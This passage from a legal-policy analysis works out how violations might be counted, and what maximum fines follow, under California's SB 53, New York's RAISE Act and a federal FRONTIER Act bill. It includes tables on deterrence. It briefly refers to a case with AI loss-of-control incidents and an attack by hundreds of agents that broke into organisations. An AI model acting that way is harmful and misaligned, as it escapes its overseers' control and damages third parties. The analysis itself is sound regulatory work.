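- In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court dealt with newspaper advertisements. It counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Circulation alone was not enough, since many subscribers never look at a given advertisement.
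- In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website. The trial judge had counted days, which was far more lenient than counting shoppers.
- In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the mesh implant case, an appeals court removed about $42 million from the penalty. That part covered conversations between sales staff and doctors, and the state had not proved what the staff said.

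The table counts violations in the OpenAI case using different units. It assumes both named defendants are liable for every violation, so each violation costs up to $5,000.

| Unit | Violations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Day that a misleading statement stayed online, over one year | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Agent in the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
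| Action that Hugging Face recovered from its records | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californian who read a misleading statement, if there were a million | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts have mostly counted victims or days, so it is doubtful that they would count agents or the agents' actions. Counting the organisations that the agents broke into would give a very small number of violations. Most of the possible penalty therefore comes from the claim that OpenAI misled the public, for which *Olson* supports counting readers.

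Counting readers requires proof of who saw which statement. Visitor logs for a safety page on a company's website do not show how many visitors were Californians or how many reached the false sentence. A judge might prefer to count days for that reason, as in *Overstock*. Even with perfect logs, a $5 billion penalty would probably be excessive for statements that cost most readers nothing.

The same approach would be hard to apply to SB 53. At $1 million per reader, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for ten readers and $1 billion for a thousand. The legislature more likely meant to count each false statement as one violation.

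### Four cases in dollars

The cases involve a developer with $600 million in annual revenue, just above the threshold for the state fines, and one with $70 billion:

1. The developer publishes its frontier AI framework 60 days late.
2. It reports a critical safety incident 30 days late.
3. It knowingly publishes a false statement that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and leaves the statement online for 90 days.
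4. It releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, and adds the safeguard 30 days later.

The table depends on these assumptions:

- Every law applies to both developers. For the federal bill, this means that the smaller one has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months.
- SB 53 and the RAISE Act count each case as one violation.
- In the RAISE Act's repeat column, a court accepts that the violation is a subsequent one.
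- The FRONTIER Act counts every day, and the false statement is in a transparency report and continues for as long as it stays online.
- Each report or document is late by the stated number of days under each law's own deadline.
- The 3% cap is hypothetical, applies to worldwide revenue in the previous year, and covers the whole case once. It has no fixed minimum, unlike the European version.

| Case | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act, first violation, from January 1, 2027 | RAISE Act, repeat | FRONTIER Act, bill | 3% cap, $600 million developer | 3% cap, $70 billion developer |
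|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 60 days late | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $60 million | $18 million | $2.1 billion |
| Incident report 30 days late | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million | $18 million | $2.1 billion |
| False statement online for 90 days | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $90 million | $18 million | $2.1 billion |
| Missing safeguard for 30 days | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million | $18 million | $2.1 billion |

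The first four amounts are the same for both developers. The federal maximum for the late framework is 10% of the smaller developer's annual revenue and about 0.09% of the larger one's, which is less than eight hours of revenue.

#### The late framework

If a California court counted violations daily, SB 53's maximum would rise from $1 million to $60 million. The federal maximum could double to $120 million, because the U.S. House of Representatives text sets the same deadline for hiring an outside compliance auditor. A developer with no framework has nothing to audit, so it may well miss both deadlines and commit two violations a day.

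There may also be no breach, because the bill gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish its framework. A new entrant that publishes on the 60th day is on time.

#### The late incident report

Different deadlines change the count even when the developer reports on the same date everywhere. If it reports 45 days after learning of the incident, it is 30 days late in California and 42 days late under the 72-hour federal rule, so the federal maximum becomes $42 million.

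The definition of an incident matters more, because a loss of control that injures nobody usually falls outside both state laws but is covered by the federal bill. If a developer reported 53 such incidents 30 days late, the maximum federal penalty would be about $1.6 billion, because the bill sets no limit for a series of violations. The maximum would be the same whether the developer had kept poor logs or hidden every incident.

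#### The false statement

The $90 million is the least certain federal amount in the table. Under section 4(e), a developer may not knowingly "make" an inaccurate statement in a transparency report. The developer would argue that it made the statement once, on the day it published the report, so it owes at most $1 million. The government would answer that the violation continues while the false report is online. It could also argue that leaving out test results violates a separate duty under section 4(d), and that this violation continues every day too. If a court accepted both arguments and counted the violations separately, the maximum would be $180 million.

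Section 4(e) does not cover the same statement when it appears in an interview or a framework, so the federal penalty is zero. State courts could count each repetition as a separate violation, so a developer that made the claim in a report, a framework and two press releases might owe $4 million in California. Unless the statute says that the 3% cap applies to a whole case, four violations could bring a penalty of 12% of revenue, or $8.4 billion for the larger developer.

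#### The missing safeguard

Everything here depends on the framework's wording. If a court accepted a reading like OpenAI's in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, all the amounts in the last row would be zero.

Even when the promise is clear, the number of violations can vary. A developer that omits the safeguard from three models might owe $3 million in California and $90 million under the federal bill. If it also falsely states that it followed its framework, it commits a second violation in California, and the maximum for one model rises to $2 million. Under the federal bill, the false claim is a second violation only if the developer knowingly makes it in a transparency report.

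### Which clauses punish lies too little and late paperwork too much

These maximums can be compared with the fines needed for deterrence under the earlier formula. On the same assumptions, the fine for the lie must exceed $537 million for the larger developer and about $4.6 million for the smaller one. If delaying the framework saves $100,000 in staff time and the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine must exceed $200,000 for either developer.

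The table divides the maximum fine by the fine needed. Below 1, even the maximum fails to deter.

| Clause | Late framework | Lie, $600 million developer | Lie, $70 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| RAISE Act, repeat | 15 | 0.7 | 0.006 |
| FRONTIER Act | 300 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 3% cap | 90 or 10,500 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too small to deter even the smaller developer from lying. The FRONTIER Act's daily count produces a penalty more than large enough to deter that company from lying in a transparency report, but only a sixth of what is needed to deter the larger company. Its maximum for the late framework is 300 times the amount needed. A 3% cap is the only clause in the table that deters both companies from lying, but it is also the most excessive for the larger company's late framework.

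These two errors have different consequences. If the maximum for a late framework is $60 million, a judge who finds that absurd can impose $200,000, although the threat of the maximum may still push a company into a large settlement. But if the maximum for a profitable lie is $1 million, a judge who thinks that is far too low cannot impose more unless the state proves more violations. That puts pressure on courts to stretch the count, for example by treating each false sentence as a separate violation, and leaves companies unable to predict what they owe.

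Daily counting also sets higher maximum penalties for breaches that last longer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a framework published 91 days late has a higher maximum than a lie about biological weapons that stays online for 90 days. A lie can do most of its damage in the first days, when customers and regulators decide how to treat a new model. If the developer corrects it after three days, the maximum penalty is $3 million.

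A statute can avoid these results by setting a different unit for each breach:

| Breach | Unit | Effect of time | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late document | Each document | A small charge for each further day | Yes, unless the developer withheld it knowingly |
| Unreported incident | Each incident, with incidents from one technical fault counted together if the developer did not know of them | A charge for each day after the deadline | Only without knowledge |
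| False statement | Each distinct false claim in each document, however many sentences it takes | The judge considers it when setting the amount | None, but the cap follows revenue or gain |
| Departure from the framework | Each missing safeguard on each model | A charge for each day that the model is in use without it | Only without knowledge |

A penalty of $5,000 a day for the late framework, capped at $250,000, would reach the cap on the 50th day. That cap equals the lowest one in the three-tier schedule and exceeds the $200,000 needed. The number of violations would matter much less for the lie, because a cap tied to revenue or gain can deter even if the lie counts as one violation.
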